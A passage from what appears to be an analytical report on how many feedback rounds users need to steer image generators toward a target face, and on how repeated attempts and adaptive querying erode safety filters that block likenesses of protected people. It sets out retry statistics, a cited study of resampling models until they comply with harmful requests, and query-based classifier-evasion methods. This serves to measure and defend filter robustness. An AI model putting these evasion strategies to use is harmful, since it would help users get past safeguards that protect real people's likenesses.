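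Users reached a satisfactory picture within 15 rounds in 77% of trials, and took 9.5 rounds on average when they succeeded. With a program that also drew on earlier users' choices for the same themes, the success rate rose to 97% and the average fell to 5.9 rounds. Earlier choices for different themes lowered the average to 7.4. One user's choices can therefore shorten a later user's search, even if the two never communicate.

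The table below converts the selection studies' averages into pictures shown.

| Study | Pictures per round | Average rounds | Pictures shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bontrager and colleagues, shoes and faces | 20 | 12.7 | 254 |
| Kruse and Connor, user alone | 9 | 37 | 333 |
| Kruse and Connor, with learning program | 9 | 18 | 162 |
| Li and colleagues, no earlier users' data | 25 | 9.5 | 239 |
| Li and colleagues, same-theme data | 25 | 5.9 | 147 |

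These totals are in the same range as EFIT-V's, at somewhere between 20 and 42 rounds, though they come from quite different tasks.

Studies of programs that combine typing with questions report fewer rounds. In *Twin Co-Adaptive Dialogue for Progressive Image Generation* (2025), 20 people completed about 600 sessions, and the most common number of rounds was four, in 21% of sessions. *Enhancing Intent Understanding for Ambiguous prompt* (2025) gives averages of 4.3 to 6.2 rounds for different versions of a similar system. Users were most satisfied with the version that took the fewest rounds.

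*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared free editing with a program that asked questions and illustrated the possible answers with pictures. Each of the 128 participants used one method for up to 15 minutes. Those who answered questions rated the match with what they had in mind about 20% higher. In this group, 77% finished within 25 steps, where a step could be answering a question, changing a requirement or requesting a new result. Participants in the group averaged about 19 steps, fewer than six of which were requests for a new result. The pictures illustrating the answers were also generated, so a filter would have had to check more than the requested results.

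Users can also go through several rounds of questions before the system generates any picture. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 people described a target image and answered up to 15 questions from an AI assistant, and the system generated a picture only at the end. The researchers had trained one version of the assistant to ask about the missing details that mattered most, and in 456 sessions it produced closer matches with fewer questions than the untrained version. In tests with simulated users, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the hidden details, compared with 28% for the untrained one.

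Such a session would query a filter on finished images only once, however long the conversation. Most of the refinement would happen in text, where only a check on the conversation could detect it.

None of these studies measured how many free written edits a person needs to reach a fixed target with a current generator. Vafa and colleagues and Jahani and colleagues used fixed targets, but analysed a set number of attempts at each (five and ten, respectively). The studies that counted rounds to satisfaction gave users special programs, and "satisfied" can mean anything from a passable picture to a close match. Their figures of roughly four to ten rounds are the best available guide to ordinary refinement, but they are weak evidence of how many rounds someone determined to get a recognizable likeness would need.

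### From composite programs to prompts

As in the composite experiments, users of prompt-based systems compare pictures and build on the better ones. The main difference is how reliably they can build on them. EFIT-V varies the chosen face directly and keeps the original in the next grid. A prompt-based service may instead start each picture from fresh random numbers, so the same prompt gives a different face every time. Jahani and colleagues had to generate ten pictures per prompt and average their scores to measure how good a prompt was. A user who sees only one picture can easily mistake a lucky result for a better prompt, or abandon a good prompt after a bad result.

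Because generation is random, resubmitting the same prompt also gives the user another chance, since it produces a new candidate that the filter must classify. Services that let users edit an existing picture or request variations on it behave more like EFIT-V, because the search can continue from that picture.

Adjusting one component in EFIT-V or one feature in CG-GAN tends to change several parts of a face at once. Written edits also cause unwanted changes, and these are less predictable. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, participants who edited freely complained that the system ignored some instructions and that parts of the picture changed from one attempt to the next. An edit that fixes the jaw may spoil the eyes, so progress towards a likeness is less steady than the composite experiments suggest.

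Unlike a composite program, a modern service may also reject a request before generating anything, or its generator may have learned to avoid certain subjects. When Jahani and colleagues reran their participants' prompts, some triggered safety errors, even though the targets were harmless, such as business images and photographs of buildings. The researchers resubmitted these prompts up to 50 times but had to drop 305 that still didn't produce enough pictures. Attempts that fail this early take up the user's time but never reach the output filter, so the filter's log would understate how long the person had been trying.

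Some services also rewrite prompts without telling the user. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, a language model added detail to one group's prompts before they reached DALL-E 3. This removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, because the added details were often unrelated to the target image. The rewriting was meant to improve the pictures, but it made the generator harder to steer towards a particular one.

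## How much each round of feedback can reveal

The searches described so far took from two to more than forty rounds. People's habits explain some of that range, but there is also a minimum that no user or program can beat. A witness using EFIT-V knows the face but can convey it to the program only through a series of choices among a few pictures, and each choice conveys only a little information. In *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, Teytaud and Gelly (2006) worked out the minimum number of rounds this takes.

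### Counting answers and targets

In twenty questions, the yes-or-no answers can come out in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, so a player can be sure of finding the right object only if there are no more than about a million candidates. Teytaud and Gelly's argument works the same way, but allows any number of possible answers to each question and some chance of failure.

Suppose each round has *K* possible answers, and the target could be any of *N* points, spaced so far apart that no final picture is close enough to two of them. After *n* rounds there are *K*ⁿ possible sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one final picture, which matches at most one target, so the search can succeed for at most *K*ⁿ of the *N* targets. (A program that also makes random choices does no better on average.) If all the targets are equally likely, the chance of success is at most *K*ⁿ/*N*. For that chance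 to be at least 1 − δ, the number of rounds must satisfy

*n* ≥ [log *N* + log(1 − δ)] / log *K*

With logarithms to base 2, the numerator is the number of bits the user has to convey, and the denominator is the maximum number of bits one round can carry. The δ term has little effect because accepting a 50% chance of failure saves only one bit. Reliable success therefore takes at least about log *N* / log *K* rounds.

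If a face is described by *d* numbers and each must be right to within a fraction ε of its range, each number has roughly 1/ε distinguishable values. *N* is then about (1/ε)ᵈ, and log *N* is about *d* log(1/ε). Doubling *d* doubles the minimum number of rounds, while doubling the precision adds only one bit per number.

### From bits to rounds

Choosing one face from nine conveys at most log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The table shows the fewest rounds of such choices that could identify a face, for different numbers of dimensions and levels of precision. Two bits per dimension distinguish four levels along each dimension.

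| Precision | 12 dimensions | 30 dimensions | 60 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per dimension | 4 | 10 | 19 |
| 2 bits per dimension | 8 | 19 | 38 |
| 3 bits per dimension | 12 | 29 | 57 |

The simulated ideal witness that Solomon and colleagues used to tune EFIT-V needed just over 42 rounds in 60 dimensions. The minimum is 38 rounds at two bits per dimension, but that precision is only illustrative, and there is no reason to think it matches the simulation's recognition threshold. At one bit per dimension, 42 rounds is more than twice the minimum. Forty-two choices can convey at most 133 bits, so 2.2 bits per dimension is a rough ceiling on the precision the simulation achieved.

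The true figure was probably lower, because a choice conveys the full 3.17 bits only if all nine faces are equally likely to be the best. If the face carried over from the last round wins half the time and the other eight share the rest equally, the choice conveys 2.5 bits on average. EFIT-V's mutations also shrink over time, so by the 42nd round a typical grid contains only four or five different faces, and the choice can convey little more than two bits.

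A program can get more information from each answer by planning its questions. *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features* (Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser, 2019) describes a program that finds a target by asking which of two objects is more like it. The program keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over where the target might be and updates it after each answer. It then picks a pair of objects whose answer will cut the distribution in half across its widest direction. Both answers are then about equally likely, so each gives as much information as possible. EFIT-V instead varies the chosen face at random, and an image service that returns several pictures for one prompt also varies them at random.

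On an easy problem, even a fixed routine can come within a constant factor of the minimum number of comparisons. Teytaud and Gelly describe one that changes one binary digit of one coordinate at a time, starting with the most significant digits, and keeps each change that brings the result closer to the target. Each comparison settles about one bit. The method needs separate control over every coordinate and a judge who never errs, neither of which a witness has.

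### More pictures or fewer rounds

Showing more pictures at once reduces the number of rounds needed, but only slowly, because the information in a choice grows with the logarithm of the number of options. The next table applies the limit to a target that takes 120 bits to specify, such as a face with 60 dimensions at two bits each. It assumes the user picks one picture per round and the chosen picture stays on the screen, as in EFIT-V.

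| Pictures on screen | Bits per round, at most | Fewest rounds | Pictures shown in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 120 | 121 |
| 9 | 3.17 | 38 | 305 |
| 18 | 4.17 | 29 | 494 |
| 81 | 6.34 | 19 | 1,521 |

Showing 81 pictures per round instead of nine halves the number of rounds but multiplies the total number of pictures by five. Large grids therefore save the user time, while comparing pictures two at a time puts the fewest before a filter. The Kent group's early simulations showed the difference in rounds, with pairs taking more than twice as many as small groups.

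Users can also convey more by choosing several pictures. Witnesses using the early version of EvoFIT chose six faces from 18, which can be done in 18,564 ways, so one round could convey up to 14.2 bits. Four such rounds could convey 57 bits, about as much as 18 rounds of choosing one face from nine. This may largely explain why EvoFIT needed so few rounds. But sorting pictures into "chosen" and "not chosen" can't convey more than one bit per picture shown, however many the user selects.

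Ranking the pictures raises that limit. Nine faces can be ranked in 362,880 different orders, so a ranking can carry up to 18.5 bits, or about two per face. Teytaud and Gelly proved that a search using full rankings can beat any search that uses only selections, but their proof uses objectives constructed for the purpose.

Teytaud and Fournier (2008), in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension*, later showed that these counts can be too high, because geometry rules out some selections when there are many candidates and few dimensions. For example, a person could split nine colour swatches into chosen and rejected in 512 ways. If the person always chooses the swatches nearest a target in a three-dimensional colour space, at most 256 of those splits can occur, so the choice carries at most eight bits instead of nine. With 18 faces in a 50-dimensional space, this correction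 makes no difference.

Rankings also help only under some conditions. In *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, Pan, Xia and Chan (2026) studied a program that searches for the small change that would improve a result fastest. It tests changes in opposite pairs, such as a slightly wider and a slightly narrower jaw, and receives a ranking of the whole batch. The simplest method uses only which member of each pair ranked higher. Comparing across pairs gives more information, but curvature can distort it, because a large change in one direction may do more damage than an equally large change in another, regardless of which direction is best.

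Pan and colleagues proved that when this distortion is small enough, using the whole ranking reduces the number of tests from around *d*/ε to around *d* + √(*d*/ε), where ε is now the permitted error in the direction. With 10,000 dimensions and an error of 0.0001, the number falls from 100 million to about 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. When the distortion can be arbitrarily large, rankings offer no such advantage.

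### Why 30 dimensions took no longer than 12

The Kent trials with remembered faces seem to contradict the table of minimum rounds. At two bits per dimension, the minimum for a 30-dimensional face-space is 19 rounds, but people took 10.7 on average. In the two 12-dimensional face-spaces, where the minimum is eight, they averaged 9.4 and 10.5.

One reason is that these volunteers could give more information in each round than an EFIT-V witness. Mist and colleagues let them choose a preferred face and also mark any of the other eight as good. That allows 9 × 2⁸, or 2,304, answers, so a round could carry up to 11.2 bits. At that rate the minimum falls to six rounds for 30 dimensions and three for 12. The volunteers needed more rounds than this in both spaces, so the information limit did not determine how many they took.

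The marks can't have conveyed close to 11.2 bits in practice. People don't use all 2,304 answers equally often, and the program used the marks only loosely. It drew the parents of the next generation at random from the marked faces, and the preferred face was twice as likely to be drawn as each of the others.

The other reason is that many of the 30 dimensions barely mattered to the people making the choices. The later principal components change a face less than the first ones. In preliminary testing for their sorting experiment, Mist and colleagues found that differences between faces were very hard to judge beyond the 12 most dissimilar pairs. They also picked target faces that neither 12-dimensional space could reproduce exactly. Volunteers working in those spaces still rated their composites about as highly as volunteers working with all 30 components rated theirs, which suggests that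 they could hardly see what was missing.

The speed of such a search depends on the effective dimension, the number of independent directions that change the judge's opinion. El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of this in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*. Their program makes a random change to all *d* numbers and keeps it if the judge prefers the result. They assume that only *k* combinations of the numbers affect the judge's answer, so any part of a change outside those *k* directions has no influence on what the program keeps. The number of comparisons needed then grows with *k* and not with *d*, even though the program never identifies which directions matter.

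Real faces won't divide so neatly into visible and invisible directions. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues present this assumption as a simplification, and neither they nor Mist and colleagues tested it. But the assumption would also help explain how real witnesses finish with EFIT-V in 2 to 25 rounds. If a witness notices only about 12 of the 60 dimensions, the minimum at two bits per round drops from 38 rounds to eight.

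The colour test shows that people can also fall far short of the limit. Matching a colour to two bits in each of three dimensions could take as few as two rounds, but volunteers took about 20. They were probably aiming for much more precision than that. Even so, 20 choices among nine swatches could have conveyed more than 60 bits, or 20 for each dimension, which is far finer than anyone can see.

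### When choices become unreliable

The calculations so far assume that the user always picks the best picture. People make mistakes, especially when the options are nearly alike, and answers that are sometimes wrong convey less information. A choice between two options carries one bit if it is always right, 0.53 bits if it is right 90% of the time, 0.19 bits at 75%, and about 0.0003 bits at 51%.

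Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, worked out how such errors affect a search. Let *f(x)* measure how far option *x* is from the goal, so that lower is better. Their model assumes that a comparison of *x* and *y* comes out right with probability at least

½ + min{δ₀, μ |*f(y)* − *f(x)*|^(κ−1)}

Here δ₀ and μ are positive constants, and κ describes how the judge's reliability depends on the gap between the options. If κ = 1, the judge is as good at telling near-identical faces apart as very different ones. If κ is greater than 1, the judge's advantage over guessing shrinks to zero as the gap closes. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, a standard psychological model of how people compare things, corresponds to κ = 2, where the advantage shrinks in proportion to the gap.

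Jamieson and colleagues then proved how small the remaining error could be after *T* comparisons in *d* dimensions. They considered smooth, bowl-shaped objectives with a single best point. For the hardest of these, even the best possible method leaves an error of at least

*c*₁ exp(−*c*₂*T*/*d*) if κ = 1

*c*₃ (*d*/*T*)^(1/(2(κ−1))) if κ > 1

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are constants. The first expression allows the error to fall exponentially, so that each halving costs the same number of comparisons as the last. The second allows only a polynomial fall. With κ = 2 the error shrinks with the square root of *T*, so each halving takes four times as many comparisons in total. A user who had made 100 comparisons would need 400 to halve the remaining error, 1,600 to halve it again and 6,400 for a third halving.

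They also designed a method that comes fairly close to these limits. It adjusts one dimension at a time by narrowing an interval step by step, and repeats each comparison until the majority answer is clear. For κ > 1, its error falls at the best possible rate as *T* grows, though it depends more heavily on the number of dimensions. For κ = 1, its error falls exponentially only in √(*T*/*d*). El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues list a 2021 method that closes most of this gap, needing about *d* log(1/ε) comparisons when reliability is constant.

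Repeating a question works well when the judge has a clear preference. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) notes that a majority vote makes a somewhat unreliable judge almost perfectly reliable, as long as the error rate stays below a fixed level. But the number of repeats needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the judge's advantage over guessing. A judge that is right 51% of the time needs about 625 times as many repeats as one that is right 75% of the time.

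Chen and colleagues later confirmed the contrast between constant and fading reliability by studying how many comparisons it takes to learn which way to move from a given point. The number is around *d* log(1/ε) when reliability is constant. It rises to around *d*²/ε⁴ when reliability fades smoothly with the gap, or *d*²/ε³ for smoother objectives, though the two cases measure slightly different things. Chen and colleagues proved that no method can do better when reliability fades, and earlier researchers had proved the same for constant reliability.

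The number of comparisons needed also depends on how quickly a judge's reliability fades as two options approach a tie. In *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022) considered judges whose advantage over chance near a tie shrinks like the gap between the options raised to a power *p*. For bowl-shaped objectives, the best possible number of comparisons grows like 1/ε²ᵖ, where ε is the error. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons if *p* = 1, as with Thurstone's model, but 64 times as many if *p* = 3.

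Asking for scores instead of choices would have the same problem. Jamieson and colleagues showed that when a judge gives noisy numerical ratings, the error still can't fall faster than in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of ratings. *Evolution Strategies with Additive Noise* proves a similar limit for a wide family of evolutionary searches.

### Quick progress, then slow refinement

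If human judges behave like Thurstone's model, a search for a face should progress quickly at first and then slow down. In the first few rounds, some faces on the screen look much more like the target than others, so the user chooses reliably and each choice conveys most of the information it can. Later, all nine faces resemble the target about equally well, and the user's choice becomes closer to a guess. EFIT-V also uses smaller mutations late in the search, which make the faces even harder to tell apart, but larger ones would mostly make the likeness worse.

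The early gain in Jackson's likeness ratings and the quick shoe matches in the study by Bontrager and colleagues fit this pattern, but neither is strong evidence for it.

Most people don't continue through the slow phase. Volunteers in the Kent trials stopped when they saw no way to improve the face, as one would expect once their choices had become guesses. Someone who keeps a photograph of the target in view should be able to choose reliably for longer and so get closer to it before progress slows, but none of these studies measured how much closer.

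When a filter is in place, a user may get a rough but recognizable likeness in the fast phase, after a few dozen pictures, but a nearly perfect copy would require the slow phase, which could take hundreds or thousands. This is an inference from searches that had no filter.

### How a user can start closer

All these minimums are worst-case limits for a target that could be anywhere in the space. An individual search can finish sooner by luck, and knowledge about the target reduces *N* before the search begins. Chumbalov and colleagues tested their approach with people looking for one of 513 film actors. Singling out one actor takes only nine bits, so five rounds could be enough if each answer picks one face out of four, which is worth two bits.

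A user also needs fewer bits if many faces would do. Teytaud and Gelly give a version of their theorem for this case, in which the number of bits depends on the share of the space that is acceptable. If one random face in a million were a recognizable likeness of the protected person, finding one would take 20 bits, or at least seven rounds of choosing from nine. If it were one in a thousand, the minimum would be four rounds. The composite studies didn't measure this share, so the minimum for a recognizable likeness could be well below the figures in the tables.

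Written descriptions can narrow a search much faster than choices do. In *GenIR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a system that draws a picture from a description and searches a collection for similar photographs. A language model that could see the target photograph simulated the user. After one description, the system ranked the target in its top ten out of 50,000 photographs about 90% of the time. Narrowing 50,000 photographs to ten takes 12.3 bits of information, nearly as much as four choices among nine faces can provide. Nine more rounds of revision raised the success rate to almost 98%.

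A prompt can carry far more information than that. Ten words drawn freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 could carry about 100 bits. These bits are hard to use because people often can't describe a face in words and generators don't follow every word. This is why the people in the study by Vafa and colleagues could write five prompts and still end up little closer to their target. The entropy limit therefore doesn't help much in estimating how many written edits a user needs. It is most useful once the user has run out of words and is choosing among variations.

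If a filter blocks 99 out of every 100 recognizable likenesses, the user has to find one of the few that remain, which adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, to the information their choices must supply. In theory, that takes only two or three more rounds of choosing from nine pictures. But the user would need some way to steer towards pictures the filter misses, and choosing the best likeness doesn't help with that. Without it, the user might have to produce about a hundred likenesses for each one that gets through.

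## What repeated attempts do to a filter's error rate

A user who needs about a hundred likenesses for each one that gets through may succeed on the first try or still be waiting after 300. Suppose that the filter misses each forbidden output with probability *p*, that the attempts are independent, and that the user learns nothing from the verdicts. The chance that the filter blocks all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one miss is

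1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 40 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 33.1% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 87.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

A filter that stops 99% of forbidden outputs will probably let one through by the 69th attempt. Cutting its error rate to a tenth means the user needs about ten times as many attempts. That may be enough to deter a person who types each request by hand, but it is much less of a deterrent to someone who submits requests with a program.

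### Why an average miss rate misleads

Real attempts are not independent. A filter with a fixed rule classifies the same picture the same way every time, so resubmitting it a hundred times counts as one attempt. Pictures drawn from the same prompt also tend to resemble each other. If the filter always classified all four pictures in a grid the same way because they were so alike, 100 pictures would count as only 25 independent attempts, and a 1% miss rate would give the user a 22% chance of success instead of 63%.

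Miss rates also differ between requests. The table below compares three hypothetical filters that each miss 1% of forbidden outputs on average. It shows the share of forbidden requests that succeed at least once.

| How the misses are spread | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| Evenly from 0% to 2% | 9.4% | 56.9% | 95.0% |
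| 10% for one request in ten, 0% for the rest | 6.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Filters with the same average miss rate look the same in a test that tries each request once. After a thousand attempts per request, though, the filter with even miss rates has failed on nearly every request, and the one with uneven rates on only a tenth of them. For a given average, uneven miss rates always lower the share of requests that eventually succeed. But the requests that the uneven filter misses most often succeed sooner, after ten attempts on average instead of a hundred.

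Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this kind of unevenness in real data. They analysed repeated attempts by language models to solve 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to get several leading models to comply with 159 harmful requests. For each item, the chance of continued failure shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all items usually shrank much more slowly, following a power law.

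The average is slow because items with tiny success rates are still unsolved long after the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if the density of items with success rate *p* behaves like *p*^(*b*−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. The evenly spread filter in the table has *b* = 1, so ten times as many attempts eventually leave a tenth as many requests unsuccessful. One model, Llama 3 8B, didn't fit the pattern because every harmful request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no items with very low success rates to slow the average.

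The harmful requests tested whole models, not separate output filters, but the same statistics apply to any mixture of easy and hard cases. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the combined checks missed 3.9% of unsafe images. If every unsafe image had the same 3.9% chance of getting through, a user who made ten independent attempts would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. If the checks instead always missed a few kinds of image and always caught the others, users who asked for those few kinds would succeed on the first attempt and the rest never would. To find out which case is closer to the truth, a company would have to generate many images for each request and record the miss rate for each request separately.

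### A filter with a noisy score

Most filters compute a score and block anything above a threshold. A simple model treats the score as the true harm plus an error:

score = *h* + *e*

Here *h* is how harmful the output really is, and *e* is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0. The filter doesn't have to be random. Two pictures that people find equally close to the protected face can still get different scores, and *e* stands for that difference. Each new picture has a new error, so a retry can succeed even though the filter hasn't changed.

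If an output's true harm exceeds the threshold by *d* standard deviations of the filter's error, the filter misses it only when it underestimates the harm by at least that much. This happens with probability Φ(−*d*), the area under the bell curve beyond *d* standard deviations on one side, so a user needs 1/Φ(−*d*) attempts on average.

However, errors may not follow a bell curve. The last column of the table uses Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. Its tails are heavier, so very large errors are more common.

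| Harm above threshold | Miss rate, bell curve | Average attempts, bell curve | Average attempts, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 | 49 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 741 | 144 |
| 4 | 0.003% | about 31,600 | 324 |

With a bell curve, the filter is much weaker against borderline content than against flagrant content. A user who would accept a rough likeness one standard deviation over the line needs about six attempts, while one who insists on a likeness four standard deviations over needs more than 30,000. This matters for faces because the composite experiments showed that people can often recognize a face even when its likeness is rated mediocre.

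Heavy tails remove most of the protection against flagrant content. The two curves differ little at two standard deviations, where a company could measure the miss rate with a few thousand test images, but they differ a hundredfold at four. A low miss rate on borderline cases is therefore weak evidence that the filter catches flagrant content.

### Why survivors are mostly mistakes

If *T* is the threshold, the filter allows an output only when *h* + *e* ≤ *T*. Rearranging gives

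*h* − *T* ≤ −*e*

A filter allows an output only if it estimates the harm to be within the limit, so an allowed output can exceed the limit only by as much as the filter has underestimated it. Users who keep the most harmful output that passes are therefore also selecting for large errors, whether they know it or not. Of pictures three standard deviations over the limit, only the one in 741 with a large enough error passes.

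With a bell curve, these pictures score only about 0.3 standard deviations below the threshold on average when they get through, so a company could find many of them by reviewing outputs that barely passed. With the heavy-tailed curve, pictures four standard deviations over the limit that get through score about two standard deviations below the threshold on average, so they would look fairly safe to anyone who relied on the score.

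Researchers study this problem under the name of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which a score equals the true value plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. The expected true value is then

average true value + (score − average score) × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

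where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the noise varies as much as the true values do, then on average half of any unusually good score is luck.

Even so, selecting by such a score helps. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that when the true value and the error follow a joint normal distribution, choosing better scores also produces better true values, provided the true values vary more than the errors, even if the two are correlated. This result helps explain why a noisy filter can work well on ordinary traffic, where nobody is choosing outputs for their errors.

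Heavy tails can remove this benefit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a bell curve, but shows that with power-law errors the score and the true value can become negatively correlated at the extreme. A theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, outputs with ever more extreme scores end up no better than average, because nearly all of the score is error. An exceptionally reassuring score from a filter would then be almost no evidence that an output is harmless. However, the theorem applies as scores go to infinity, and a user only has to get below a threshold.

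Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured a similar effect in programming. They had language models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether that program was correct. A wrong program that passed the basic tests corresponds to a false negative here, although the researchers call it a false positive because their tests are meant to detect good programs instead of harmful outputs.

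The more attempts a model needed, the more likely the accepted program was to be wrong. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradual for Code Llama. It occurred because models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving harder tasks on which a passing program was more often wrong. The tests themselves did not depend on earlier attempts or become less accurate. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best policy for all four models they compared was to give up after at most five attempts, even if attempts cost nothing.

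The same sorting should happen with a safety filter. Most harmless requests pass the first time, so their users don't need to retry. The requests still being retried after many blocks include a larger share of forbidden ones, so an output that finally passes is more likely to be a false negative than one that passes immediately. Some of these requests are still harmless, such as those from the novelist with the invented face. The programming experiment doesn't show how large either group would be.

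### When the user learns from verdicts

So far the user has succeeded only by chance. The filter's verdicts become useful to the user when its errors follow a pattern. Suppose the filter scores one kind of picture one standard deviation too low, and the user notices that such pictures pass more often. In the bell-curve model, a picture of this kind that is three standard deviations over the threshold passes as often as an ordinary picture two over, so the average number of attempts falls from 741 to 44. For a picture four over, it falls from about 31,600 to 741.

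In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) stated this kind of learning as a mathematical problem. In their example, a spammer has written an ideal sales message and wants to change it as little as possible to get it past a spam filter. The spammer starts with one blocked message and one allowed message, and can submit messages to see which ones the filter blocks.

Each message *x* is a list of features, such as which words it contains. The cost of using *x* instead of the ideal message *x*ᴬ is

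*a(x)* = Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢᴬ|

where *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i*. Removing the product's name might cost more than removing an ordinary word. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest value of *a(x)* for any message that the filter allows. The spammer's task is to find an allowed message with that cost, or close to it, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Polynomial growth means growth like *D*² or *D*³, where *D* is the number of features, as opposed to exponential growth like 2ᴰ.

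Lowd and Meek solved the problem for linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and block a message if the total is too high. If the features are continuous numbers, the spammer can get as close as desired to the smallest change that works. If each feature is either present or absent and all changes count equally, the spammer can find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer can find a good enough message without knowing how the filter works. This matters because even working out whether a particular word ever affects the verdict can be computationally intractable.

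In tests on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the method found a message within 17% of the minimal cost in more than half of the successful runs. The worst result was 50% above the minimum. Typical runs took thousands of queries or more. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the method never found a starting point from which it could learn.

### Finding one gap without mapping the boundary

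Five years later, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to any filter whose blocked or allowed region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not a crescent. Linear filters qualify because a flat boundary makes both regions convex.

They called the task near-optimal evasion, which means finding an allowed point whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. They proved that, for the costs Lowd and Meek used, polynomially many queries are enough whichever of the two regions is convex.

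The reason is easiest to see when the blocked region is convex. The points that cost at most *C* form a diamond around the ideal point, with two corners for each of the *D* features. If every corner is blocked, so is everything between them, and the minimal cost is at least *C*. If any corner is allowed, the minimal cost is at most *C*. A user can therefore find out whether the minimum is above or below *C* with at most 2*D* queries, then repeat the test with a different *C* to narrow the range.

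Mapping the whole boundary of a convex region can take exponentially many queries. Evasion takes fewer because it needs only one good allowed point.

A polynomial number of queries can still be huge. When the allowed region is the convex one, the number of queries needed by Nelson and colleagues' method grows roughly as *D*⁵. For a 128-number face embedding, *D*⁵ is about 34 billion, before any constants or logarithmic factors.

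The way the user measures cost also matters. If cost is straight-line distance from the ideal point and the blocked region is convex, Nelson and colleagues proved that the worst case requires at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((*D*−2)/2)

queries. Even a user who would accept twice the minimal distance (ε = 1) would need at least 74 million queries in 128 dimensions. This is a limit for the hardest convex shapes, and a simple, known shape can be far easier.

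### How well the assumptions fit modern filters

The theorems assume a fixed filter that always gives the same verdict on the same query. A typical stateless filter meets this condition between updates. Anthropic's exchange classifier meets it only in part, because the same response could get a different verdict in a different conversation. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge gained from one version of a frequently retrained filter would help against the next.

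A bigger problem is that the user must be able to query any point in the feature space. A request for a face with only one of its 128 embedding numbers changed would mean nothing to most users, and an image generator couldn't reliably draw that face. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this obstacle for email, where every query has to be a real message. They also note that answers may be noisy or only partly visible.

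Convexity is also doubtful, because modern filters are neural networks, and their design generally doesn't make either region convex in the space of pictures or sentences. For instance, averaging two photographs of the same person in different poses may produce a double image that a face-recognition network doesn't match to anyone.

Without convexity, a filter can be either harder or easier to evade. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that allows only two points out of an exponentially large number. A user who knows the worse of the two can find the better one only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. But a complicated boundary may have so many gaps that almost any search finds one. The theorems show that a filter can be easy to evade even when it is hard to reverse-engineer, but they don't predict how many queries a user would need to evade a current filter.

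### Where the user and the filter disagree

Near-optimal evasion is a threat to a spam filter because a slightly altered message still sells the spammer's product. It may not help someone who wants a picture of a protected face, because changing the picture enough to pass the filter could remove the likeness they wanted.

If the goal itself is forbidden, the search can succeed only with a picture in which the user recognises the protected person but the filter does not detect them. If there are no such pictures, the filter's miss rate is zero, and the search will fail regardless of how many times the user retries or how they use the filter's verdicts.

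Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, give a formal version of this region. If *f(x)* is the classifier's answer and *h(x)* is the correct one, the error set is

*E(f)* = {*x* : *f(x)* ≠ *h(x)*}

The likeness filter should block a face if people who know the protected person would recognize that person in it, and pass it otherwise. Its error set consists of recognizable faces that it passes (false negatives) and other faces that it blocks (false positives). The forger has to find a false negative. The novelist starts with a false positive and only has to find a similar face that the filter correctly passes, so a few small changes may be enough.

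The likeness filter blocks an unusually simple region, a ball in embedding space centred on the registered face. If the user judged likeness by exactly the same distance, near-optimal evasion would be trivial, because every point just outside the ball would be equally good and the user could find one by moving away from the centre until the filter stopped blocking. But if the threshold is where people stop recognizing the person, the resulting picture would be useless for forgery, and the user would have evaded the filter without obtaining anything forbidden.

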